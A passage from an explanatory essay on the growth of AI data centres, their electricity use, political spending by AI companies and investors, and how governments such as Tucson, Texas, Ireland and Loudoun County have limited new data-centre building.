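The physical changes are easier to measure. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that use but drives much of the growth. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Once companies have built power lines and data centres, they have a reason to keep using them, much as a state with granaries has a reason to keep collecting grain.

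AI needs electricity because every running copy of a configuration requires computing power, but the political spending on AI results from people's decisions. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored one. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more safeguards. None of these donors gave at the request of an obedient AI, and they wanted different laws.

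Wealthy companies have not always got their way. Large technology companies supported a measure in a US budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The following month the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data-centre project that would have needed the city's water. The refusal led the developer to continue outside the city with a design that used less water.

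Texas had used tax breaks to attract data centres, but in 2026 it paused grid approvals for them. Such a pause delays new sites but leaves existing ones running, and companies can sometimes avoid the grid by generating their own power. Ireland's grid operator also in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s, but the existing ones kept growing and used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again, provided that data centres have enough generation or storage of their own to match their demand.

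These refusals show that governments can still set terms. The governments also gave up fairly little, because a place that has not yet built a data centre loses only what it hoped to gain from one. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres and gets more than a third of its general revenue from taxing them. In March 2025 its supervisors ended the automatic right to build more in many areas, so each new proposal there now needs their approval. The county could afford to limit new building, but if it closed its existing data centres, it would have to find another way to pay for its schools.
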